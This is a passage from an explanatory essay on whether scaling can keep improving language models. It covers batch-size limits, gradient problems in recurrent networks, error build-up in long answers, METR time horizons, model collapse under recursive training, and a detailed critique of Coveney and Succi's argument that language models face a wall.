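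*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) also found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of data and hardly at all on model size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the fitted formula as 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the critical batch is about 12 million tokens, so training takes about 120,000 steps. With 100 times more data, the batch could grow only about ninefold, so training would need about 11 times as many steps. If each step took ten seconds, the run would last 159 days instead of 14, however many chips were available.

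This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and the exponent is uncertain. Schaipp lists fitted exponents from 0.38 to 0.69 for the best batch size, which would imply 4 to 17 times as many steps. The critical batch size therefore limits how much parallel hardware can shorten training, but not the loss that a long enough run can reach.

### A solvable model of time and size

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, worked out how training time and model size jointly determine the loss in a simplified network. The target is a weighted sum of very many features. The kth feature has a variance proportional to k^−b across the data and contributes an amount proportional to k^−a to the target's variance. The model's only inputs are N random mixtures of these features, and it learns one weight for each mixture by gradient descent.

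As in the simpler linear models described earlier, a model of size N captures roughly the first N features, and the rest leave a loss proportional to

N^−(a−1)

if training lasts long enough. (For very easy tasks the exponent is different.) Scarce data give the same exponent, but time has a different one, because gradient descent learns a feature more slowly if it varies less. The kth feature takes a time proportional to k^b, so after t steps the model has learned about t^(1/b) features, and the loss is proportional to

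t^−((a−1)/b)

if the model is large enough. When the two limits are in balance, t^(1/b) equals N, so the number of steps should grow as N^b. Computation is proportional to N × t, which means that the best model size grows as C^(1/(1+b)) and the best training time as C^(b/(1+b)).

In one of their simulations, a was 1.5 and b was 1.25, so the exponents are 0.5 for size and 0.4 for time. With 100 times more computation, the best choice is a model about 8 times larger and a run about 13 times longer, which cuts the loss to 36% of its earlier value. If all the extra computation goes into size instead, the loss stops falling at a level set by the training time. A longer run would end this plateau, though it would look like a limit on scaling.

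The two features in the table for the two-layer network produce two visible steps in the loss, but many features learned one after another add up to a smooth power law, as in the theory of skills. When every training step uses fresh data, as in most language-model pretraining, the model has no separate data limit, and small batches add noise without creating a plateau.

The model's main weakness is that it cannot learn features, so it describes only lazy networks. Bordelon and colleagues measured a and b for an image classifier and predicted a computation exponent of 0.05, which matched a linearized version of the network. Ordinary versions, which learned features, improved faster, so the theory does not put a lower bound on the loss of real networks. It does explain why the exponents for time and size can differ.

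### Recurrent networks

Recurrent networks face a more serious obstacle. For a network to learn that an early item in a sequence matters for a later answer, training must trace the early state's effect through every step in between by multiplying the slopes of the network's update rule at those steps.

Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi showed in 1994 that this conflicts with stable memory. Suppose a single neuron stores one bit by the rule

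next x = tanh(2x)

which has attractors at about 0.96 and −0.96. An input can push the neuron towards one of them, and it then stays there. The slope at each attractor is 0.17, so a small disturbance shrinks to 17% at every step, which is what makes the memory reliable. But the gradient shrinks by the same factor. After ten steps, the trace of the original input is less than two hundred-millionths of its first size, and training can hardly tell that the input mattered. With a slope of exactly 1 the gradient would survive, but then small disturbances would accumulate instead of fading. The argument applies to any network that stores information in attractors of this kind, so adding neurons does not remove the conflict.

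The opposite problem, exploding gradients, arises when a recurrent network has to imitate a chaotic system. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz, 2021) observes that the product of slopes in the gradient also defines the Lyapunov exponent. It proves that gradients stay bounded if the network settles into a stable fixed point or cycle, and grow without limit if the network is chaotic. A network that reproduces a chaotic system must itself have a positive Lyapunov exponent, so its gradients explode if it learns the task. With an exponent of 0.1 per step, they grow by a factor of about 500 million over 200 steps.

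LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler relative) use gates, which are learned controls on how much of the old state a network keeps. The proof covers both designs, so gating does not avoid this problem. Restricting the weights so that gradients cannot explode does not help either, because it also rules out chaos. Mikhaeil and colleagues instead replaced the network's state during training with real observations, at intervals chosen from the Lyapunov exponent. At an exponent of 0.1, doing this every ten steps limits gradient growth to a factor of 2.7. The network can then learn the chaotic system, so the obstacle comes from one training method rather than from the network itself.

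Gates do help with vanishing gradients. Livi (2025), in *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked how far back a network can learn to look with a given amount of data. Let f(n) be the strength with which an event n steps in the past still affects the weight updates. Training can detect the event only if this signal stands out from random noise, and the number of training sequences required is proportional to

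f(n)^−κ

where κ is 2 for ordinary bell-curve noise and larger when extreme fluctuations are common. If f falls exponentially, the data requirement grows exponentially with distance.

Livi measured f in several trained networks. In the simplest one, with a constant gate, f fell by about 5% per step, so with ordinary noise, looking 100 steps further back would take about 22,000 times as much data. In an LSTM, f fell by about 0.4% per step, and the same extension would take 2.2 times as much. In a GRU, f fell roughly as a power law, and doubling the distance would take about 3.7 times as much. For a design with fast exponential decay, this limits what more data can achieve. Gates move this limit to much longer distances, but Livi expects exponential decay to return at long enough distances in any such network. The measurements come from one artificial task, and other training settings would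 give different rates.

Recurrent networks also become harder to train as they grow. According to *Learning rate collapse prevents training recurrent neural networks at scale* (2025), the largest usable learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of neurons, so the limit for a network with 10,000 neurons is a hundredth of the limit for one with 100. A smaller rate need not slow learning, since more weights contribute to each change in the output. But larger networks took longer to learn even after the researchers rescaled the parameters to match the network's size. The paper concerns networks that neuroscientists use as models of the brain, and it suggests restricting their connections to a few dimensions as a possible remedy.

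Attention avoids the vanishing gradient between distant tokens because each token can draw directly on any earlier one, so the gradient passes through the network's layers instead of through every token in between. Consistent with this, Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs performed about as well as transformers early in a passage but worse later. During pretraining, a transformer also receives the real earlier tokens instead of its own predictions, so errors in its output cannot build up from one token to the next.

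## What happens when a model's output becomes its input

A language model generates each token of an answer from the tokens before it, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for everything that follows. The same loop occurs more slowly when developers train a new model on text from an older one.

### Errors in long answers

In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that models that write one token after another are doomed. Suppose each step of an answer is correct with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole. An answer of n steps is then correct with probability p^n, which falls exponentially with length. The success rate reaches one half at

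n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. That is 69 steps at an accuracy of 99% per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. On a test of single steps, going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

The formula assumes that the error rate never changes and that the model never corrects itself. A simple dynamical system drops the second assumption:

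e(t+1) = r × e(t) + noise

Here e(t) is the size of the error after t steps, and r is the factor by which each step multiplies the existing error. If the noise has a typical size of 1 and r is 0.9, the error levels off at about 2.3, however long the answer is. If r is 1, the error grows as the square root of the number of steps and reaches 10 after 100 steps. If r is 1.1, it reaches about 30,000 in the same number of steps. Halving the noise halves all these figures, but the error stays bounded only if r is below 1. A check that removes a fifth of the error at every step would lower r from 1.1 to 0.88, and the error would level off at about 2.1.

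The same reasoning applies to answers that are either right or wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of making correct work wrong and a 20% chance of repairing wrong work, the work is wrong about 5% of the time, however long the answer is. In LeCun's argument, the chance of repair is zero. Majumdar also proves that a perfect checker that corrects the text at intervals limits the accumulated error. Whether errors ruin long answers therefore depends on how well models find and repair them, which has to be measured.

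### How success falls with task length

The research organization METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this horizon doubled about every seven months. Horizons for 80% success grew at nearly the same rate but were four to six times shorter.

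Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a continuous version of LeCun's formula fitted METR's data well. The formula assumes a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failure in each minute the task would take a human, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. They were about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours, when a constant hazard would have cut them to 0.4%.

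In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve:

success rate = exp(−(t/s)^k)

where t is the task's length and s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls with length if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows what this means for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

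| Task length | Success rate, constant hazard | Success rate, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 6% |

The two curves differ most at the ends, where there is little data. A third curve, which METR uses, fits slightly better than Hamilton's and predicts a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows the task lengths at which agents are 99% reliable.

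Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a falling hazard curve cannot show that agents settle into a task and make fewer mistakes. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 1 per hour. Most attempts at the hard tasks fail early, so after three hours nearly all the surviving attempts are at easy ones. The average hazard falls from 0.55 to 0.16, although it never changed within any task. Even a hazard that rises during every task can produce a curve with k below 1.

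Running each task several times helps show how the hazard changes within a task. If every task had a constant hazard, four successes out of four on a task would be as likely as one success on a task four times as long, so the 50% horizon for four successes would be four times shorter than the horizon for one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, this implies that k is about 1.6 within tasks and that the hazard rises as the work goes on.

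That conclusion assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this kind of assumption in four experiments with two open models on an artificial task. Asking for twice as many steps always lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions, and the longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest single cause. If the same is true of METR's tasks, its data cannot be used to distinguish errors that build up from steps that were harder to begin with.

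The horizons are also uncertain. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated them for 14 models using a larger set of tasks, and the new figures were generally within the old margins of error. A later forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that horizons have recently grown tenfold a year, whereas doubling every seven months would mean about 3.3-fold. It also notes that the 50% and 80% horizons, which used to grow together, have diverged, and reports a suspicion that measurement noise inflated the latest 50% figures. According to Zhao, another analysis found that allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

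None of these problems casts much doubt on the long rise in horizons, and the exponential decline LeCun described has not stopped it. But the agents' training methods and tools also changed, so the trend does not show what scaling alone would have achieved.

### Errors in a model's own history

Sinha and colleagues isolated the effect of length with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. When answering without written reasoning, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the gains did not appear to shrink with size.

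Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, contrary to the first assumption in LeCun's formula. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones with a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, models of over 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the next answer became, and larger models were no less susceptible. One plausible reason is that pretraining teaches models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to contain more of them.

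Scale therefore reduced the errors caused by long inputs but not those caused by earlier errors. "Thinking" models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before each answer, were equally accurate at turn 100 regardless of what the history contained. Removing old turns from the prompt also helped, but telling ordinary models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

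Written reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn. Without it, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters could do no more than about six. With it, GPT-5 could do 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, each with a success rate of at least 80%. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.99% per addition. These models are from 2025, and adding numbers is far simpler than most real work, where an agent may have many possible actions at each step.

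In METR's transcripts, agents also seem to have become better at correcting errors in more realistic tasks. A newer model was much more likely than an older version of GPT-4 to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. Agents still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback, which is where errors are hardest to notice.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested thinking models on puzzles of increasing size. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero, even when the prompt included the solution method. Many readers took this as evidence that the models could not really reason.

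Sinha and colleagues reply that the models failed at executing the plan rather than finding it, since they initially followed the correct plan for many steps. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so a constant error rate per move is enough to produce a sudden collapse as disks are added. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of a perfect solution is 88% for 7 disks, 36% for 10 and 2% for 12.

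Alex Lawsen objected that the longest solutions did not fit within the models' output limits, that some of the Apple study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models could write a short program to solve large Hanoi puzzles. These objections do not explain the study's finding that models wrote less reasoning as puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they had room for more. A constant error rate does not predict this decline, but the decline may reflect how the models were trained rather than any limit on what they could learn.

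### Text that settles into cycles

A value of r below 1 keeps errors bounded, but it does not ensure that the process settles on a good result. Repeated paraphrasing, for example, tends to end in a two-step cycle. Wang and colleagues found this cycle in all the models they tested, which ranged from 7 billion to more than 72 billion parameters, and model size had no consistent effect. The cycle persisted when they varied the prompt at random and even when they alternated between four different models, so the models must share a preference for certain phrasings.

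The same happened when models repeatedly polished a text, clarified it or translated it back and forth. All these tasks are roughly reversible, so the previous version is a good answer to the next request. Over time, each version became easier to predict from the one before, and alternative wordings sampled at the same step became more alike. After the first few rounds, further rounds produced almost no new text.

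A similar limit applies when a model is asked to improve its own answer. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), revision without outside feedback usually stops helping within a few rounds, and models often fail to correct an error even when someone points to its location. If a model cannot tell a better answer from a worse one, another round changes the wording but does not tend to improve the answer.

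### The stock of human text

Model-generated text matters for pretraining because the supply of human text is finite. Meta trained its first Llama models on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that all public human text totals about 300 trillion tokens, within a factor of about three. They expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

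Three hundred trillion tokens would be 20 times as much text as Llama 3 used, and training on them would take 400 times as much computation if parameters grew in proportion. By the published Chinchilla formula, the data term would then be 0.036 nats, so a model of any size would have a loss of at least 1.73, compared with the formula's floor of 1.69. Developers can stretch the supply somewhat, since Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating the same text up to four times works almost as well as having new text.

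Human text is therefore limited, but the remaining gap in average loss is small. The gap matters more for rare facts and skills, which need many examples. Models can generate unlimited text, which can fill the gap if training on it does not make later models worse.

### Model collapse

Language models can degrade when trained on text generated by earlier models, a process that Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next version on text the first had written, and so on. Rare content disappeared first. Later versions produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with errors that the first model would hardly ever have made.

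A bell curve shows the mechanism. Draw n numbers from a bell curve, calculate their mean and variance, then draw the next n numbers from a new bell curve with those values, and repeat. The usual unbiased estimate gives

new variance = old variance × χ² / (n − 1)

where χ² is the sum of the squares of n − 1 independent random numbers from a standard bell curve. The multiplying factor averages exactly 1, so over many repetitions of the experiment, the average variance stays constant. But the logarithm of the factor averages about −1/(n − 1), because a fall of 10% outweighs a rise of 10% when the two are multiplied. After k generations, the typical variance is therefore about

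original variance × exp(−k/(n − 1))

With 100 numbers per generation, the variance falls to 36% of its original value after 100 generations and 0.6% after 500. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance goes to zero with certainty. The mean also shifts randomly in every generation, and the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

Collapse can be very slow. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that with n numbers per generation, it takes roughly n generations, so a million numbers per generation would delay it for about a million generations. Rare items disappear much sooner, so facts that appear only once, which models already find hardest to learn, are also the first to be lost. By their formula for words, about 37% of the words that occur once in the original text disappear in the first generation,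 and only about 16% are left after ten. A word that occurs 1,000 times will almost certainly survive a hundred generations.

### Keeping the original data

This form of model collapse happens only if developers discard the human text after the first generation. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of it in every round, performance declined only slightly. The earlier map explains why. If a share a of each generation's training data is real, that data pulls the new model's mean back towards the truth, and r equals 1 − a. At 10%, r is 0.9, and the error levels off at 2.3 times the noise from one generation.

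Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved a stronger result for a simple linear model. If each generation's data replace the old data, the squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the new data are instead added to everything collected before, the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the total. Its noise shifts the model by 1/i as much, which contributes 1/i² to the squared error, and the sum

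1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

never exceeds 1.65. The error stays bounded even though the share of human data shrinks towards zero. Making the dataset bigger is not enough on its own. If every generation trains on a larger but entirely new synthetic dataset, the contributions fall only as 1/i and the total grows without limit, though slowly.

Experiments with small language models matched the theory. The models had 9 to 125 million parameters and were trained on simple children's stories. Their loss rose from generation to generation when new data replaced old, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. In an image model trained on faces, accumulation only slowed the decline, and later generations lost details such as glasses. For text, the collapse looks like a result of bad data management that developers can avoid, but avoiding it does not by itself make the next model better than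 the last.

### Checking before training

To improve by training on its own output, a model needs a way to separate good output from bad. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested this on arithmetic. A transformer trained on 10 million unchecked examples from another model did worse than that model, despite having 50 times as much training data. When a perfect checker selected the examples, accuracy nearly doubled.

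Real checkers make mistakes. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a linear model whose checker accepts only examples that are close enough to its own predictions. They proved that repeated training draws the model towards the checker's estimate. In a simplified version of this process, each round halves the gap between the model's error and the checker's. If the checker's error is 0.2 and the model's starts at 1.0, the model's error falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and then approaches 0.2. A model that starts with an error of 0.1 gets worse, approaching the same 0.2. A stricter checker changes how quickly the model's error approaches that value, but not the value itself.

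Within that limit the gains can be large. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then on 40 rounds of its own checked output. Its final digits looked comparable to those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. The checker supplied the missing knowledge by accepting or rejecting each generated image. In this kind of self-training, the quality of the checker determines where performance plateaus, and adding parameters or synthetic data does not raise that plateau.

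### Must closed self-training fail?

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, argues that models cannot improve themselves indefinitely by learning from their own output. Zenil treats self-training as a dynamical system in which a share a of each generation's data comes from the real world. The argument has three parts:

1. With a finite sample and no real data, each generation misses some rare possibilities, so diversity shrinks.
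2. As a approaches zero, r approaches 1, and the model's mean drifts away from the truth in a random walk.
3. Processing data cannot create information about its source, so a model that learns only from its predecessor cannot know more about the world than its predecessor did.

Zenil extends the argument to groups of models that train on each other's output, and concludes that they would converge on a shared but distorted picture of the world.

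The second part of the argument assumes both that the share of real data shrinks and that every generation adds the same amount of noise. If each generation instead trained on twice as many samples as the last, the squared errors would add up to at most twice the first one, even with no new real data. The accumulation result is another case in which the error stays bounded as the share of real data goes to zero. Both exceptions only prevent decline, and the third part of the argument would still rule out improvement.

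That part is correct for facts about the world, since no amount of self-training will reveal a stranger's birthday. It is much weaker for mathematics and programming, where the difficulty is often computation rather than missing information. The axioms already determine which theorems follow from them. A model that learns to find proofs has gained no information in Zenil's sense, but it can do something it could not do before. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and Go and, by playing against itself, learned to play both far better than any person.

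A program that checks proofs or runs code also breaks the closed loop, because its verdict does not depend on the model's probabilities. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 1,000, selecting the successful attempt adds about 10 bits of information that those probabilities did not contain. Zenil accepts this exception where a formal, executable environment defines the truth, but argues that no perfect checker exists for open-ended language and reasoning. A learned checker would suffer from the same drift, and a crude fixed one would have flaws that the model could learn to exploit. Yi and colleagues' results support a milder version of this claim, since progress with their imperfect checkers stopped at a plateau and did not end in total collapse.

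The exception is broad. AI systems have already proved results in theoretical computer science that no person had proved before. These proofs are hard to reconcile with Zenil's claim that current generative models only recombine what people have already written, though they do not show that a model can train itself without limit. Passing tests is weaker evidence than a proof, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs. Models that train on their own code therefore depend on the quality of their tests.

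Even a perfect checker can only select from what the model produces. If a problem's solution turns up once in a thousand attempts, training on the successes can make it common, but if it turns up once in 10^20, the checker will reject every attempt and the model will learn nothing. Easier problems may then serve as steps, if each one brings the next within reach. Parity problems with a secret set of positions have no such steps unless someone supplies them. It is still an open empirical question how often hard problems in mathematics, programming and science come with a usable series of easier ones, and the theorems on model collapse do not address it.

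## The argument that language models face a wall

In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) use the physics of complex systems to argue that scaling cannot make language models reliable. Their argument draws on small exponents, long chains of computation and training on synthetic text. They conclude that raising reliability to scientific standards is "intractable by any reasonable measure". They define a wall as a point beyond which more resources make results worse, and they accept that scaling is "wall-free, for now". So they claim that progress requires too many resources, and they offer a theory of why.

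In this theory, a network's layers are the steps of a dynamical system. Each layer's nonlinear function distorts the signals that pass through it, so inputs that follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) produce outputs that don't. In complex systems, such non-Gaussian distributions often have heavy tails, so extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Averages over heavy-tailed data converge slowly, so uncertainty persists even with a great deal of data, which Coveney and Succi call "resilience of uncertainty". They regard the small scaling exponents as its symptom, and warn that errors could accumulate until a model's output degenerates, especially if the model is trained on synthetic data.

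The exponents are small whether or not this explanation is right, but without a sound explanation, there is no reason to think they must stay small.

### From bell curves to heavy tails

The paper's equation for a network is, in essence,

output = f(W × input − b), repeated for each layer

where W stands for the weights, b for constant offsets and f for the activation function. If f is a straight line, a bell curve stays a bell curve. If f bends, the network stretches some regions of its input more than others, and the bell shape disappears. This step is correct, and a network that preserved bell curves could indeed learn very little.

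A distribution can lose its bell shape without gaining heavy tails, as Coveney and Succi concede in an appendix. Their main example, tanh, makes the tails lighter. Its outputs lie between −1 and 1, so they have no long tail, and with large weights they bunch near the two ends. Kurtosis, a common measure of tail weight, is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a bell curve but only 1 for outputs bunched like this. For ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, it is 5.4, but the remaining tail is half of a bell curve and so is not heavy.

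More layers do not change this. A standard theorem in probability covers any function whose output changes by at most K times the change in its input. If the inputs are independent standard bell curves, the chance that the output is more than t away from its mean is at most

2 × exp(−t²/(2K²))

which falls as fast as the tail of a bell curve. With fixed weights and tanh or ReLU, every network described by the paper's equation is such a function, so it cannot turn bell-curve inputs into a power-law tail at any depth. K can be enormous in a deep network, however, so the theorem still allows large outliers over some range.

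The equation also leaves out attention and normalization, both of which tend to restrain extreme values. Trained transformers might still produce heavy tails, but Coveney and Succi do not measure whether they do.

The equation also does not show that errors accumulate. The paper tracks how the network changes volumes, and errors can grow even when volumes do not. If each layer doubles lengths in one direction and halves them in another, volumes stay the same, but an error in the first direction doubles at every layer. To show that errors accumulate, one would need the largest Lyapunov exponent of a trained network, or the factor by which each step of an answer multiplies earlier errors.

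### Resilience of uncertainty

In an appendix, Coveney and Succi try to measure the effect of heavy tails. They take the fourth root of the tail measure above, which gives 1.32 for a bell curve, and apply it to the Cauchy distribution, whose density is proportional to 1/(1 + x²). Its tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite, so they cut it off at ±100. They put the result at about 100 and conclude that the same accuracy requires 100², or 10,000, times as many samples. But they forgot to take the fourth root. By their own definition the result is about 2.7, which by the same reasoning means about seven times as many samples.

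Even a factor of 10,000 would not explain a small exponent. As long as the variance is finite, the error of an average over n samples falls as 1/√n, which is the rate the appendix itself uses. Heavy tails only increase the constant in front.

An infinite variance can lower the exponent. Suppose the chance of a fluctuation larger than x falls as x^−a, with a between 1 and 2. The error of an average then falls as

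n^−(1 − 1/a)

and an exponent of 0.1 requires a to be about 1.11. Fluctuations ten times larger would then be only 13 times rarer. Nothing in the paper derives a tail like this. Better statistics can also avoid the slow rate. The average of Cauchy samples never settles, for example, but their median approaches the center at the usual 1/√n.

Small exponents can also arise without heavy tails. Stone's theorem gives them for functions of many inputs, even with Gaussian noise, so they are not necessarily the "smoking gun" of non-Gaussian fluctuations that Coveney and Succi call them.

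### Ten billion times the resources

Coveney and Succi compare language models with Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by averaging random samples. Monte Carlo error falls with an exponent of 1/2, so a tenfold cut takes 100 times as many samples. At an exponent of 0.1, which they consider the most optimistic value for language models, the same tenfold cut takes 10^10 times the resources. At 0.05, the exponent for computation, it takes 10^20 times.

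The arithmetic is right, but it applies a power law to the whole loss. No amount of computation could cut Chinchilla's whole loss tenfold, because that would take it far below the fitted floor. Cutting the reducible loss, the part above that floor, tenfold would take about 3 million (10^6.5) times the computation under the published Chinchilla exponents, or about 360,000 times under the refitted ones.

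Monte Carlo's error still falls much faster with added computation. Monte Carlo needs 100 times as many samples to cut its error tenfold. A language model's reducible loss behaves roughly like the square of the error in its probabilities, so cutting that error tenfold means cutting the loss about a hundredfold, which would take about 10^13 times the computation by the published formula. That is much less than 10^20 but no more feasible. However, the two methods solve very different problems, since Monte Carlo estimates a single number while a language model learns a function of every possible text.

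None of these figures is the amount of scaling needed to make ten times fewer mistakes. Coveney and Succi accept that slightly wrong predictions of the next word are often harmless, but argue that the difference between loss and error would disappear if models had to do quantitative science. The difference could remain even then, because a small fall in the average loss can come with a large improvement in predicting the few tokens that decide whether a calculation succeeds.

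### Spurious correlations

Coveney and Succi add that larger datasets contain ever more meaningless patterns. They rely on *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016), which uses Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. For example, the string 01100110 has no three equal digits that are evenly spaced, but adding either 0 or 1 to the end creates such a triple. All 512 binary strings of nine digits contain one. Likewise, any group of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers.

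These theorems are correct, but the patterns they guarantee are small. Some binary strings of 5 trillion digits contain no 38 equal digits at evenly spaced positions. Researchers can also calculate how much pattern is unavoidable and subtract it. Pawliuk and Waddell did this in *Using Ramsey Theory to Measure Unavoidable Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2019) for the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress, classing each pair of members as similar or dissimilar. Whatever the data, just under a quarter of all groups of three members must consist entirely of similar pairs or entirely of dissimilar ones, so only a larger share can be meaningful.

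Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They prove that most long strings are random, meaning that no program can shorten them much. Fewer than one in 10^82 strings of 2,048 bits can be shortened by 13.6%. Coveney and Succi conclude from a similar calculation for 1,024 bits that spurious correlations outnumber true ones by about 10^39 to 1.

That calculation counts possible strings, not the patterns within one text. It shows that compressible texts, which include every English book, are rare among all strings. If the ratio measured true correlations, more compressible texts would have fewer of them, which is backwards, because regularities make a text compressible.

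A learner also does not have to rely on every pattern in its data. More data make chance correlations more numerous but weaker. Among a million pairs of unrelated quantities, each observed 10,000 times, the strongest chance correlation is about 0.05. With a trillion observations, the strongest among even a trillion trillion pairs would be only about 0.00001. Chance correlations are most likely to mislead when the number of quantities grows but the number of observations does not. Chance patterns in the training text do not help with new text, so a model that relied on them would have a higher test loss, but test loss has fallen as datasets have grown.

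The critics have a better case here, because held-out text from the same source cannot expose every false pattern. *AI needs physics more than physics needs AI* (Coveney and Highfield, 2026) describes a model that learned to predict the orbits of planets but failed to apply Newton's laws to related tasks. It had found shortcuts that worked for the orbits it was trained on. But such shortcuts come from the choice of data and training task, and Ramsey theory does not cover them.

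Calude and Longo also argue from dynamical systems theory that the past is a poor guide to the future. A system's average time to return to a region equals 1 divided by the probability of being in that region. Suppose 100 balls start in one of two urns, and every second one randomly chosen ball moves to the other urn. All the balls will be back in the first urn after an average of 2^100 seconds, which is trillions of times the age of the universe. If a system has many dimensions, a forecaster who waits for an old state to recur therefore needs an impossible amount of data. This limits forecasting by close analogy, but not AI weather models, which learn rules that also apply to states absent from their training data.

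### Later versions of the argument

No detailed independent reply to the 2025 paper appears to have been published by December 2026, but its authors have answered some criticisms. In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) respond to the objection that the loss has a floor. They argue that the error of a good numerical method goes to zero as resources grow, so a floor is a sign of a faulty method. They define a running exponent as the percentage fall in the total loss for each 1% increase in a resource. If the floor is 1% of the starting loss, it dominates once the resource has grown about a millionfold, and the running exponent becomes very small.

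For language, though, much of the loss floor is the unpredictability of the text. Even an ideal predictor of fair coin tosses has a running exponent of zero. The published Chinchilla formula gives a running exponent for computation of about 0.019 at Chinchilla's size and 0.010 with 100 times the computation. The exponent falls mainly because less reducible loss remains.

In the 2026 paper, Succi and colleagues also replace the heavy-tail explanation with Sharma and Kaplan's exponent of 4/d, where d is the dimension of the data. They conclude that any dataset with d above 40 must have an exponent below 0.1. But 4/d is a lower bound on the exponent, as they note, so a high dimension does not force the exponent to be small. They put d at about 100, which would give 0.04, whereas the Chinchilla exponent for parameters is 0.34. In *A new kind of science*, Hansen and Succi (2026) put d at about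 40 and are more hopeful about combining machine learning with physical insight.

Succi and colleagues add that rough data would lower the exponent to 4h/d, where h measures smoothness and is 1/3 for the velocity of a turbulent fluid. Their reasoning supports a lower value, 2h/d, because sloping pieces fit a rough curve no better than flat ones. With h = 1/3 and d = 40, that is 0.017. Roughness might matter for a network that models turbulence, but nobody has shown that text is rough in this sense.

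Coveney and Highfield go further than the 2025 paper by stating without qualification that activation functions produce heavy tails. They do list measuring the effect of spurious correlations as work for the next few years. They also worry that, because models have more parameters than the roughly 4 billion distinct 32-bit numbers, many parameters must be equal and therefore redundant. But equal parameters in different places have different effects, just as repeated letters do in a book.

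### Mathematics in 2026

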